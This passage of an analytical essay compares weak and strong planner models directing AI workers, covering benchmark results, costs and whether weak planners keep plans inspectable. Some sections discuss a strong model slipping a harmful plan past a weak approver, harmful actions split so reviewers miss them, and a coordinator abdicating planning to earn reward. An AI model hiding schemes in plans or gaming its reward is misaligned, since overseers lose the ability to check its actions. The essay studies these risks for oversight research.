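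In another workflow, the Conductor delegated the planning. It prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose a strategy and break it into subtasks, then prompted the other workers to follow Gemini's plan. Nielsen and colleagues call this abdication. It is a sensible way to earn the reward, but it makes a strong model the decomposer in this workflow, rather than the Conductor.

The first worker in every workflow also received the user's full question along with its subtask, and later workers could often read everything that came before. A worker could therefore ignore a poor instruction and solve the problem anyway, like the solvers in Wu, Bai and colleagues' distillation experiments. The published workflows are only examples, so they don't show how often the Conductor split questions, forwarded them or abdicated.

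### A coordinator that cannot write a plan

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), also at Sakana AI, took the idea of a weak coordinator much further in *TRINITY*, using a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The system discards all the text this model writes. Instead, a small added component reads the model's internal state and chooses which of the same seven workers to call next and whether that worker should act as a Thinker, a Worker or a Verifier. Thinkers propose plans or criticise earlier attempts, Workers do the work, and Verifiers decide whether to accept the answer. Each receives the question and a record of the previous turns. The system stops when a Verifier accepts an answer or after a fixed number of turns, usually five.

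Training adjusted fewer than 20,000 parameters. Xu and colleagues used an evolutionary method that tries about 32 slightly different versions of the coordinator, runs each one 16 times and moves towards those that did best.

With no tight limit on the length of workers' answers, the system scored 86.2% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 83.8% for GPT-5. A tiny model can therefore coordinate a system that outperforms a frontier model. But the tiny model can't decompose tasks itself because it has no way to describe a subtask, so the plans come from whichever large model it appoints as Thinker.

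Even so, Xu and colleagues' ablations suggest that planning mattered least. The full system averaged 70.4% on the four benchmarks it trained on. Removing the Thinker role lowered the average by 1.8 points, and removing all three roles lowered it by 3.4. Letting the coordinator assign roles but limiting it to one model lowered the average by 4.5 points with GPT-5, the best of the three models tested, and by more with the others.

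The coordinator may only need to recognise what kind of question it has received. A simple classifier could tell with 100% accuracy, from the coordinator's internal state, which of the four benchmarks a question came from. A coordinator that recognises a programming question can make a good choice by sending it to GPT-5, the best available model for programming, without understanding the question any further.

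TRINITY and the Conductor used the same workers, the same token limit and similar test questions, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what written instructions add. On the four familiar benchmarks, the Conductor averaged 72.4%, only 2 points more than TRINITY. On three unfamiliar ones, it led 61.9% to 54.2%. Most of that larger lead comes from AIME, where the gap is 5 problems out of 30. The two systems also differ in size and training method, so the instructions may not account for all of the Conductor's advantage.

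### Does size still matter after training?

Nielsen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Conductor in the same way as the 7-billion-parameter one. By the end of training, the two chose the same workers about equally often, and both outperformed the other systems in the comparison on LiveCodeBench. The larger one still had a clear lead, which Nielsen and colleagues attribute to better instructions.

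In one example, the 3B model prompted its first worker for a final value "without explanations, equations, or steps", because the user wanted the answer in that form. It then prompted a second worker to verify the result, but that worker had no steps to check and would have had to solve the problem again. The 3B model chose suitable workers but made a decomposition error by applying a rule about the final answer to an intermediate step.

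An orchestrator may need more than 4B parameters to produce valid decompositions. *SciOrch* (2026) reportedly trained an 8B orchestrator to direct 16 commercial models, but a 4B one failed to decompose tasks validly.

These results suggest that how large an orchestrator needs to be depends on what it has to do. A 0.6B model can learn to pick a worker. A 3B model can write workable instructions, and a 7B model writes better ones. The results don't establish a minimum size, because the systems differ in other ways and a better training method might help the smaller models.

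### Knowing the workers

The small orchestrators' victories over large ones are less surprising than they look, because the large models hadn't trained for the role. When GPT-5 took the Conductor's place and could use all seven workers, it scored 50.9% on LiveCodeBench, far below the 82.9% it scored alone. It relied too much on weak open models, for example by having one of them check the final answer. Nielsen and colleagues then limited GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to the three strongest workers:

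| Orchestrator | LiveCodeBench | AIME | BigCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, untrained for the role | 67.4 | 93.3 | 33.1 | 86.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained for the role | 70.3 | 93.3 | 35.1 | 87.6 |
| Conductor (7B) | 83.9 | 93.3 | 37.9 | 87.5 |

The Conductor's large advantage was on LiveCodeBench, where it had trained on earlier problems from the same benchmark. On the other three benchmarks, it averaged 72.9%, compared with 72.0% for Gemini and 70.9% for GPT-5. The Conductor had learned in training that Claude Sonnet 4 was much weaker than GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench, which GPT-5 and Gemini didn't account for.

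Other large models made similar mistakes. When Xu and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to replace their 0.6B coordinator, the system averaged 53.8% instead of 70.4%. In Su and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 called GPT-5-mini more than twice as often as it called itself, which probably explains why it did worse with a team than with basic tools alone. *SwarmBench* (2026) reportedly found that knowledge of worker abilities mattered most among the aids it tested.

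This finding helps a developer who wants to use a weak planner, because knowledge of the workers is easy to supply. A table of each worker's past results would be short, readable and fairly easy to produce. But the finding also means that these experiments don't measure how much a planner's weakness limits the system. Measuring that would require giving a large orchestrator the same training as the small one and comparing the two with the same workers, which none of these experiments does.

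### Writing one procedure for a whole benchmark

A weak model can also direct a strong one by writing a program that calls it. Nie, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-for-Strong*, trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to write such programs in Python. The small model reads a description of the task, writes a program and runs it on practice questions. It then receives the score and some of the program's mistakes, and writes a new version. After ten rounds, it has a single program for the entire benchmark.

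In training, a program scored 1 if it beat every earlier version, 0.5 if it beat only the previous one, and 0 otherwise. Training took about one GPU hour and used 212 records of such attempts.

When GPT-4o-mini answered the questions, the programs designed by the small trained model did better than those from two other automated methods that used GPT-4o as the designer. The difference was largest on GSM Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems with awkward numbers, where the small trained model's program scored 76.6% and the better of the other two scored 52.5%. A program can run code as well as call a model, so some of this gain may come from doing the arithmetic in Python.

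Nie and colleagues also tested an untrained version of their method, which appears to have used GPT-4o as the designer. It scored 60.6% on GSM Hard, so training the small model apparently helped more than replacing it with a larger one.

The small model could test a procedure on questions with known answers and fix it, as Ought's developers did. This helps when the planner will face thousands of similar questions, but not when it has a single new task.

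The orchestrator's programs could also raise scores without splitting the task. They might reword a question more clearly, ask it several times and take the most common answer, or have the model check its own work. A higher score is therefore evidence that a weak model can design a good procedure for a strong one, but that procedure may not involve splitting the task.

### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

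The Conductor never trained on AIME, BigCodeBench (a harder set of programming tasks) or GPQA Diamond. When the workers could reason at length, it beat the best single worker on all three, but not by much:

- on AIME, by 93.3% to 90.8%, which is less than one of the 30 problems
- on BigCodeBench, by 37.9% to 37.5%, or about half a problem out of 148
- on GPQA Diamond, by 87.5% to 84.8%, or about five questions out of 198.

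A user choosing a single model wouldn't know in advance which one would do best on each benchmark, so the practical advantage is somewhat larger.

The gains were much larger when the workers had tight limits on length and reasoning. Under those limits, the Conductor scored 66.7% on AIME and the best worker scored 46.7%. A workflow with several calls lets a worker reason for longer, and most of that benefit disappears if the worker can reason for longer on its own. AIME also leaves little room for improvement once a single model scores above 90%, but these results still give some reason to expect less from such workflows as workers become better at reasoning.

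TRINITY also carried over to new benchmarks with small gains. It solved one more AIME problem than the best single worker, did slightly better on GPQA Diamond and tied with Claude Sonnet 4 on BigCodeBench.

The weak designer trained by Nie and colleagues also did well on benchmarks it hadn't trained on. It scored 45.9% on GPQA and 95.4% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 42.0% and 92.1% for the better of the two automated methods. But these benchmarks weren't entirely unseen, because the designer received ten rounds of feedback on practice questions from each one.

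### Do they carry over to new workers?

Su and colleagues ran the most direct test of unfamiliar workers. They replaced the pool of models with one that included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o and several open models, none of which the orchestrator had used in training. The orchestrator received descriptions of them, as before.

| Model in charge | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, new workers | 12.6 | 34.9 | 38.3 |
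| GPT-5, new workers | 16.4 | 54.8 | 44.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, new workers | 17.8 | 53.6 | 43.4 |
| Trained orchestrator, new workers | 22.0 | 73.8 | 48.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, basic tools only | 19.8 | 63.5 | 46.0 |

The orchestrator's training carried over to the new workers. It was still the best model at managing the team, and its lead over the untrained Qwen3-8B on FRAMES grew from 7 points with the old workers to 39 with the new ones. It therefore can't have relied only on a memorised preference for GPT-5.

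But its own scores fell sharply, from 37.1% to 22.0% on HLE and from 80.2% to 48.8% on τ²-bench, where it was only 2 to 3 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 with basic tools. The new pool didn't include GPT-5, and the system's results on these benchmarks seem to depend mostly on its strongest model. The orchestrator beat Claude Opus by 10 points on FRAMES. Questions there require several facts from different articles, so searching for one fact at a time may be more useful.

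Nielsen and colleagues also trained their Conductor further on random subsets of its seven workers. With only the open models, it outperformed Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10%. The open models were weaker workers but not new ones, because the Conductor had used all of them in training.

### How much room is left?

To estimate how much an orchestrator could improve, developers often let it try each question many times and count a success if any attempt is right. *Maestro*, another trained orchestrator, reportedly scores 70.1% with one attempt per question and 84.9% when any of 16 attempts may succeed. The difference of nearly 15 points is not necessarily the gain that better orchestration could bring.

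Much of the gap could be luck. Suppose a system always answers 65% of the questions correctly, never answers 15% correctly, and guesses among four options on the remaining 20%. With one attempt, it scores 65 + 5 = 70%. With 16 attempts, it will almost certainly guess right at least once on each question in the last group, so it scores nearly 85%. These are almost exactly the two scores reported for *Maestro*, but the example system's entire gain comes from guessing.

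Even when a correct attempt isn't a guess, the system has to recognise it, and the orchestrator doesn't have the answer key used to count successes. Recognising a correct program may be easy if there are good tests, but recognising a correct answer to a hard science question can be as difficult as finding it.

The attempts also differ in how well the workers carry out their plans. A worker may make an arithmetic mistake in one attempt and avoid it in the next, even with identical instructions. More reliable workers could prevent those failures without any change to the orchestrator.

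Xu and colleagues report another kind of ceiling, the share of questions that at least one of their seven workers answers correctly alone. A system that only picks a worker can't exceed it. The main attraction of decomposition is that a team might solve problems that none of its members can, so a score above this ceiling would be good evidence of something more than routing. TRINITY comes close to the ceiling on three of four benchmarks but stays below it on all four.

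Repeated attempts can also understate what is possible, because all 16 come from the same orchestrator, and a better one might produce a plan that this one never would.

An experimenter could separate these effects by having the workers carry out a single plan 16 times, then having the orchestrator write 16 different plans and the workers carry out each one once. If the share of questions with at least one success is about the same in both cases, the orchestrator's choice of plan explains little of the gap, and a better planner would have to write plans unlike any of the 16.

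## What does a weak, inspectable planner cost, and can the loss be recovered?

The main practical objection to inspectable planners comes from competition between developers. It has four premises:

1. A system does worse with a weak planner than with a strong one and the same workers.
2. People can properly inspect a planner only if it is weak.
3. The resulting loss is large.
4. Developers won't accept a large loss in exchange for inspection.

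If all four are true, developers will use strong planners that nobody can check. But any one of them could be false while the others are true. In Kim and colleagues' web research tests, a Claude team did no worse with a weak orchestrator than with a strong one. People might also be able to inspect a strong planner, which would remove the need for a weak one. In PEAR's office tasks, the somewhat weaker GPT-5-mini planned about as well as GPT-5, although GPT-5-nano did much worse. And developers might accept even a large loss in performance if a law, an insurer or an important customer required them to have plans checked.

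The argument can therefore hold for some tasks and fail for others. A developer might lose nothing by using a weak planner to pay bills but lose most of a system's value by using it to run a research project.

### Working out the cost

The capability lost by using a weak planner can be calculated from a role-swap table as the system's success rate with the strong planner minus its rate with the weak one, both taken with the workers the system will use.

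Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, tested every pairing of three models as planner and executor on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. They used 158 tasks that an agent without a planner had failed in all 25 attempts, five with each of five models. The planner received the request and a picture of the first page, then wrote one plan that it couldn't revise. The executor had up to 30 actions to carry out the plan. Each pairing attempted every task five times.

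With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the executor and plans written as numbered steps, the system solved 10.7% of the tasks at least once when GPT-4.1-mini planned, and 5.7% when Gemini planned. The capability cost of using Gemini as the planner is then

10.7 − 5.7 = 5.0 percentage points

or 47% of the successes the system had with the better planner.

The size of the loss depends on how success is measured. A task counts as solved if any of the five attempts succeeds. On the tasks it solved, the system succeeded in 47% of attempts with GPT-4.1-mini's plans and 53% with Gemini's. Multiplying these rates by the share of tasks solved gives the average success rate per attempt, which is 5.0% with GPT-4.1-mini and 3.0% with Gemini. By this measure, the loss is only 2 percentage points, or 40% in relative terms.

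Both figures are uncertain, because 10.7% and 5.7% of 158 tasks are only 17 and 9 tasks. It is also unclear which model is the stronger planner, since with GPT-4.1-mini as the executor, Gemini's numbered plans scored 7.0% and GPT-4.1-mini's own scored 5.1%. Picking the largest gap in a table and then calling the lower-scoring planner weak will tend to overestimate the loss.

### The same planners in other formats

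Zambrano and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the format of a plan matters. They had each planner write four kinds of plan: a numbered sequence of subgoals, a checklist of requirements, pseudocode (a rough program in simplified language) and a prose narrative. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved at least once.

| Planner | Executor | Sequence | Checklist | Pseudocode | Narrative |
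|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 5.1 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-4.1-mini | 5.4 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1-mini | 7.0 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 5.1 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.5 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 3.2 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.7 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
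| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.9 | 7.0 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.7 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 7.6 |

The 5-point loss calculated above falls to 1.3 points if the planners write checklists and 1.9 if they write narratives. With pseudocode, Gemini's plans score 1.2 points higher than GPT-4.1-mini's. Some of a planner's apparent weakness may therefore come from a format that doesn't suit it or its executor.

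No format was clearly best overall. On average, the nine pairings solved 6.3% of tasks with narratives, 6.0% with either sequences or checklists, and 5.1% with pseudocode. The most consistent pattern was that Qwen, as an executor, did best with checklists, whichever model wrote them.

The executor made a larger difference than the planner in Zambrano and colleagues' results, although they emphasise how much the planner matters. Averaged over formats and partners, the best planner solved 6.5% of the tasks and the worst 5.5%. The best executor solved 7.9% and the worst 4.5%.

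They also conclude that planning made impossible tasks possible, because at least one of their planning systems solved 45 of the 158 tasks that the original agent had always failed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the planning systems together made at least 180 attempts at each task, compared with the original agent's 25. An agent with a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail all 25 attempts 78% of the time, but will succeed at least once in 180 attempts 84% of the time. The planning systems could therefore have solved many of these tasks without being any better than the original agent.

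### From short tasks to long projects

A loss measured on short web or office tasks doesn't show how much a weak planner would cost on a long research or engineering project. In one of PEAR's comparisons, a system completed 70% of its tasks with the stronger planner and 49% with the weaker one, a loss of 21 points. Suppose a project consists of several stages, each as hard as one of those tasks, and fails if any stage fails:

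| Stages | Stronger planner | Weaker planner | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 49% | 21 |
| 5 | 17% | 3% | 14 |
| 10 | 3% | 0.1% | 3 |

As the project gets longer, both systems' success rates approach zero, so the gap between them in percentage points shrinks. But the proportional gap grows, and on the ten-stage project the stronger planner succeeds about 35 times as often as the weaker one.

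If the system can recognise a failed stage and retry it, however, both planners eventually finish. If the attempts are independent, the weaker planner needs 2.04 attempts per stage on average and the stronger one 1.43, so the weaker planner requires 43% more work. The same 21-point loss could therefore make a project hopeless or only add work, depending on how well the system can check its own progress.

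Long projects also involve different planning problems. Chen and colleagues list failures that short tests don't reveal, such as losing track of an earlier decision, drifting from the original goal and declaring a half-finished job done. A planner that writes good plans for booking a hotel may be bad at noticing these failures. The steps of a research project are also hard to predict, as Anthropic notes about its research system, so the planner has to keep changing the plan as it learns more.

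A better measure for long projects would be the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, compared across planners with the same workers. For many purposes, a weak planner would be tolerable if it reduced that length from ten hours to eight, but not if it reduced it to twenty minutes. The role-swap experiments with agents have reported success rates on fixed sets of fairly short tasks, and those rates can't be converted into task lengths.

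### Weak and inspectable are different properties

A small model can be opaque and a strong one can write a readable plan, which contradicts the competitiveness argument's assumption that a planner must be weak for people to inspect it. TRINITY's 0.6-billion-parameter coordinator is about as weak as a language model can be and still direct a system, but it chooses a worker and role without giving reasons. Anyone who wanted to know why it made a choice would have to study the numbers inside the model. GPT-5, by contrast, can write a plan in PEAR's format, with a short rationale for every step.

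A readable plan lets people check what the system is going to do. For example, they can see that step four sends a customer list to an outside company, and ask why. The model's stated reasons are harder to check, even if the model is small, because they are just text it has learned to produce.

A weak planner has more trouble hiding a scheme in its plans because it is bad at deceiving people, but the system loses capability because the planner is bad at planning. A model could be good at dividing tasks and bad at almost everything else, like the decomposer trained by Wu and colleagues, which could answer only 6% of its own subquestions. The competitiveness argument would then fail, because the planner's weakness would cause little loss. Nobody has shown that a model can plan a long project well and still be unable to deceive the people who read its plans. The two abilities may be hard to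 separate, since both require predicting what others will do.

The results on plan formats are mildly encouraging for inspection, because the formats most people find easiest to read, narratives and numbered sequences, did at least as well on average as the others. A checklist may be even quicker to read, but it can leave the order of the work to the executor, so someone who approves a checklist may be approving less of what will happen.

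### Training the planner

Developers can try to recover the lost performance in several ways, some of which leave people with less to inspect. *AGENTORCH* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these on 650 business procedures that use services such as Slack, Jira and Salesforce. Each procedure had about five variants, which had different inputs and could take different paths through the work.

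In the main test, a model wrote a complete workflow, including branches and loops, before it saw any inputs. A program then ran the workflow in a simulation with no further help from the model. Liu and colleagues compared this with letting the same model choose one action at a time, after seeing the result of the previous one. Half of the score measured how closely the run matched a reference run in its tools, order, inputs and path, and the rest measured whether it made the right changes, such as updating the correct record.

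| Model | Whole workflow at once | Whole workflow, built with checks | Whole workflow, after training | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.2 | 22.8 | – | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8 | 6.9 | 27.2 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.5 | 34.9 | – | 43.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28.6 | – | 42.0 | 53.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.4 | – | – | 63.5 |

AgentOrch executes every model's workflow in the same mechanical way, without a worker model. It therefore isn't a role-swap experiment, but differences in the first column do come from the workflows themselves. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with Qwen3-4B lowers the score by 33 points.

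Training recovered part of this loss. Liu and colleagues trained five models on 3,000 other procedures, each paired with a correct workflow, which raised their scores by 12 points on average. Qwen3-4B's score nearly doubled, and Qwen3.8-27B came within 5 points of Claude Opus 5. As with the trained orchestrators, the large model did not receive the same training.

A trained planner still writes a complete workflow that people can read, so this kind of training doesn't make the plan harder to inspect. But the training signal probably matters. Liu and colleagues trained the models to reproduce correct workflows or rewarded them for coming close. Rewarding only the final result, as the Conductor's developers mostly did, gives the planner no incentive to keep its plans clear or to write them itself. Training also makes the planner stronger, which reduces any protection its weakness provided.

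### Letting the planner see results

Every model that Liu and colleagues tested did better when it could see each result before choosing the next action than when it wrote the whole workflow at once. The weaker planner gained more, with the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3-4B narrowing from 33 points when they wrote whole workflows to 22 points when they worked step by step. Qwen3.8-27B working step by step also scored higher than Claude Opus 5 writing the whole workflow at once.

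The advantage of working step by step has shrunk as models have improved, from 41 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to less than 9 for Claude Opus 5 with thinking turned on. But a larger model wasn't always better at writing whole workflows. Qwen2.5 scored 16% with 32 billion parameters and 10% with 72 billion.

When Liu and colleagues gave six models the inputs before the models wrote the workflow, the average score barely changed, falling by 0.2 points. The benefit therefore seems to come from seeing what the tools return, making decisions one at a time, or both.

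Step-by-step planning is the hardest of these methods to inspect because there is no complete plan to approve. People could approve each action separately, but the step-by-step agents made about 23 times as many model calls per procedure, partly because a finished workflow could be reused for all the variants. Actions that look harmless individually can also be harmful together. Copying customer records into a spreadsheet is routine, and so is sharing a spreadsheet with a supplier. Someone who sees the two actions an hour apart may not notice that the supplier will receive the customer records, which would be obvious in a plan that listed both.

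Web agents lose some reliability this way too. Zambrano and colleagues also tested a single agent that wrote a new plan at every step. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it solved 9.5% of the tasks at least once, compared with 5.7% for fixed plans in the same numbered format, but it was less consistent on the tasks it could solve. Such agents sometimes got stuck in loops or marked a subtask as finished too early.

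A compromise is to let the planner revise the whole plan after a trial run. Liu and colleagues ran each workflow, showed the model what had happened, and had it write a new version, up to three times. This raised the scores of all eight models by 6.2 points on average. The improvement was almost the same on variants the models had received no feedback about, so they had fixed the workflows instead of just fitting them to particular inputs. People can read each new version before it runs. But the trial runs took place in a simulation, where mistakes did no harm. Many real tasks have no good simulation, so someone has to approve the first version knowing that it may be wrong.

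### Checking the plan before it runs

Many of the mistakes in these workflows were visible before anything ran. A step might supply text where a tool required a number, or refer to the result of a step that didn't exist. A simple program can find such errors without understanding the task.

Liu and colleagues tested these checks on their own by giving three models only the errors found before execution and having them revise their workflows. This raised the average score by 4.0 points, compared with 5.3 for the full method with trial runs. The checks recovered 75.5% of the gain from replanning, although the share ranged from 50% for Qwen3-30B to 86% for Qwen3-4B.

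The checks raised Qwen3-4B's score by 4.2 points, only 15% of the 28 points it would have gained from working step by step. This result therefore does not show that checks recover three quarters of what a weak planner loses.

Checking helped some models much more when a program checked the workflow as they wrote it. In another test, the model added one step at a time, and the program accepted the step or returned an error. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 2.2 to 22.8, which closed almost two thirds of the gap to its score when working step by step. Llama-3.3-70B rose from 10.5 to 34.9. The average gain for six models was 10 points, but Qwen3-4B did worse, and Qwen3-30B hardly changed.

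These gains leave the system almost as easy to inspect. The weak model still writes the whole plan, people can read the checking program and its error messages, and nothing runs until the workflow is complete. The checks also remove trivial errors that would otherwise waste a reader's time.

However, a workflow can pass every check of this kind and still do the wrong thing, such as sending a correctly formatted refund to the wrong customer. Most of the weak models' failures in AgentOrch were errors of form that made the workflow impossible to run. On a research project, a weak planner is more likely to write a valid plan that investigates the wrong question. Finding that mistake requires a person or model that understands the task, and even a strong model's criticism raised success only slightly in Sun and colleagues' tests. A strong critic would also influence the plan, so people would need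 some way to check the critic too.

### Letting a strong worker write the plan

The most direct way to recover the lost performance is to have a strong worker draft the plan and the weak planner approve it. The weak planner still has formal control over the plan, and the system gets plans as good as the strong model can write. The Conductor did something like this when it left planning to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

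If the weak planner approves nearly every plan the strong model proposes, the system loses almost no capability, but there is little reason to have a weak planner because it no longer determines what the system does. Inspecting the planner can show why it approved a plan, but not why the strong model proposed that plan instead of another.

A benchmark score would not reveal the problem. Suppose 90% of the strong model's drafts are sound. A planner that approves every draft gets a sound plan 90% of the time. A planner that rejects half of the unsound drafts and a tenth of the sound ones, and asks for a new draft after each rejection, gets a sound plan 94% of the time. That difference is too small to detect on a hundred tasks. To find out whether the planner catches unsound drafts, an experimenter would have to insert drafts with known faults and count how many it rejects.

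Even that test covers only the faults the experimenter thought of. To get a harmful plan approved, a strong model could choose one that the weak model was unlikely to recognise as harmful. Ought's judges missed gaps in the evidence for most of the false claims they accepted, although the experts who argued for those claims were much less capable of deception than a future AI system might be.

Drexler's open-agency model relies on separate critics and limits on action. If those safeguards work, the planner doesn't have to be weak. But if the safety case depends on the planner being unable to hide a scheme, having a strong model write the plan removes that protection.

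Anthropic sells a tool with a similar structure, although it designed the tool to save money. A smaller model does the work and can call a stronger "advisor" model, which returns a plan or a correction. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the smaller model controls only when to call the advisor, because the system sends the entire conversation rather than a question. For coding tasks, Anthropic suggests instructing the smaller model to give the advice "serious weight", but to depart from it if a step fails in practice or direct evidence contradicts a specific claim.

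The same documentation shows that a plan's readability has little to do with the strength of the model that wrote it. Developers can read the advice if the advisor is Claude Opus 4.8. If it is the newer Opus 5.5, the advice is encrypted in what the developer receives, and only the smaller model gets it in plain text. In both cases, the system discards the advisor's reasoning and passes on only its conclusions.

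### What developers do

Anthropic's research system of June 2025 used a strong planner, Opus 4, to direct cheaper Sonnet 4 subagents. The company reported no test with the roles reversed. Anthropic says such systems succeed mainly because they use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, and the choice of model and the number of tool calls explained most of the rest.

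Early versions of the company's strong planner started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, so the developers wrote rules into its prompt: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Rules like these are short and readable, and a weak planner could use them too.

By July 2026 Anthropic was recommending that developers use a stronger model either as the planner for a weaker one or as its advisor. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports the company's figures for each arrangement. When Claude Fable 5, then an expensive top model, planned and Claude Sonnet 5 did the work, the pair reached 96% of Fable's score on BrowseComp at 46% of the cost. When Sonnet 5 did the work and consulted Fable 5, it reached about 92% of Fable's score on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, at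 63% of the cost. The two results come from different benchmarks, so they don't show which arrangement is better.

The savings also depend on the task. On BrowseComp, according to a guide on claudefa.st, the team scored 86.8% at $18.53 per problem, while Fable alone scored 90.8% at $40.56. On an easier set of problems, which required far less reading, Lance Martin of Anthropic found that the team cost 60% more than Fable alone and performed no better.

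With the advisor tool, the smaller model is in charge and does the work while the stronger one supplies the plan, so it doesn't test a weak planner with strong workers. The results do suggest how much a good plan helps a weak worker. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% on BrowseComp alone and 41.2% with Opus 4.6 as its advisor. Even with that advice, it scored 29% lower than Sonnet 4.6 alone, probably in part because it was still weaker at carrying out the work.

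Another of the company's comparisons is harder to interpret because it changed three things at once. Sonnet 4.6 with an Opus advisor scored 2.7 points higher than Sonnet alone on a set of programming tasks and cost 12% less. But Sonnet alone had thinking turned on, while the version with the advisor had it turned off and used a special prompt.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has also tried both orders. ZenML's *Multi-Model Routing for Cost-Efficient AI Code Generation* describes an earlier "Smart Friend" tool, which let one model query another for advice, and a later "sidekick" design that moves work between models during a session. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), the company said that its Devin Fusion system uses a frontier model for planning and difficult decisions and cheaper models for implementation. It claimed that the system achieves results at Fable's level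 with a 40% saving, and said that it was not a large step up in capability.

These developers talk mostly about price. According to a notebook in Anthropic's cookbook, in which a top model plans while a cheaper one reads the web, "the point here is the cost structure, not the team design".

Price alone would lead developers to pair a strong planner with weak workers, even if a weak planner with strong workers performed equally well. Workers usually process far more text than planners. Suppose the planner uses 5% of the tokens, the workers use 95%, and the strong model costs five times as much per token as the weak one. Compared with an all-strong team, using weak workers saves 76% of the cost, but using a weak planner saves only 4%. The popularity of strong planners is therefore poor evidence that planning is the bottleneck.

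A price change can also make a different design the better choice, even if the models' relative abilities stay the same. Martin (2026) reports in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* that Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort on a coding benchmark for a third of the cost. Part of the saving came from a lower price for rereading stored text. After such a price cut, a developer who had split work between models to save money might find it cheaper to use one strong model for everything.

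Developers accept lower scores when they save enough money. Anthropic recommends a team that scores 4 points lower than Fable alone because it costs less than half as much. A weak planner with strong workers offers no comparable saving, so a developer would choose this setup only if they, their customers or their regulators valued being able to inspect the planner. None of these companies has published a comparison of Sonnet and Fable as planners for the same Fable workers, which would show how much performance that developer would give up.
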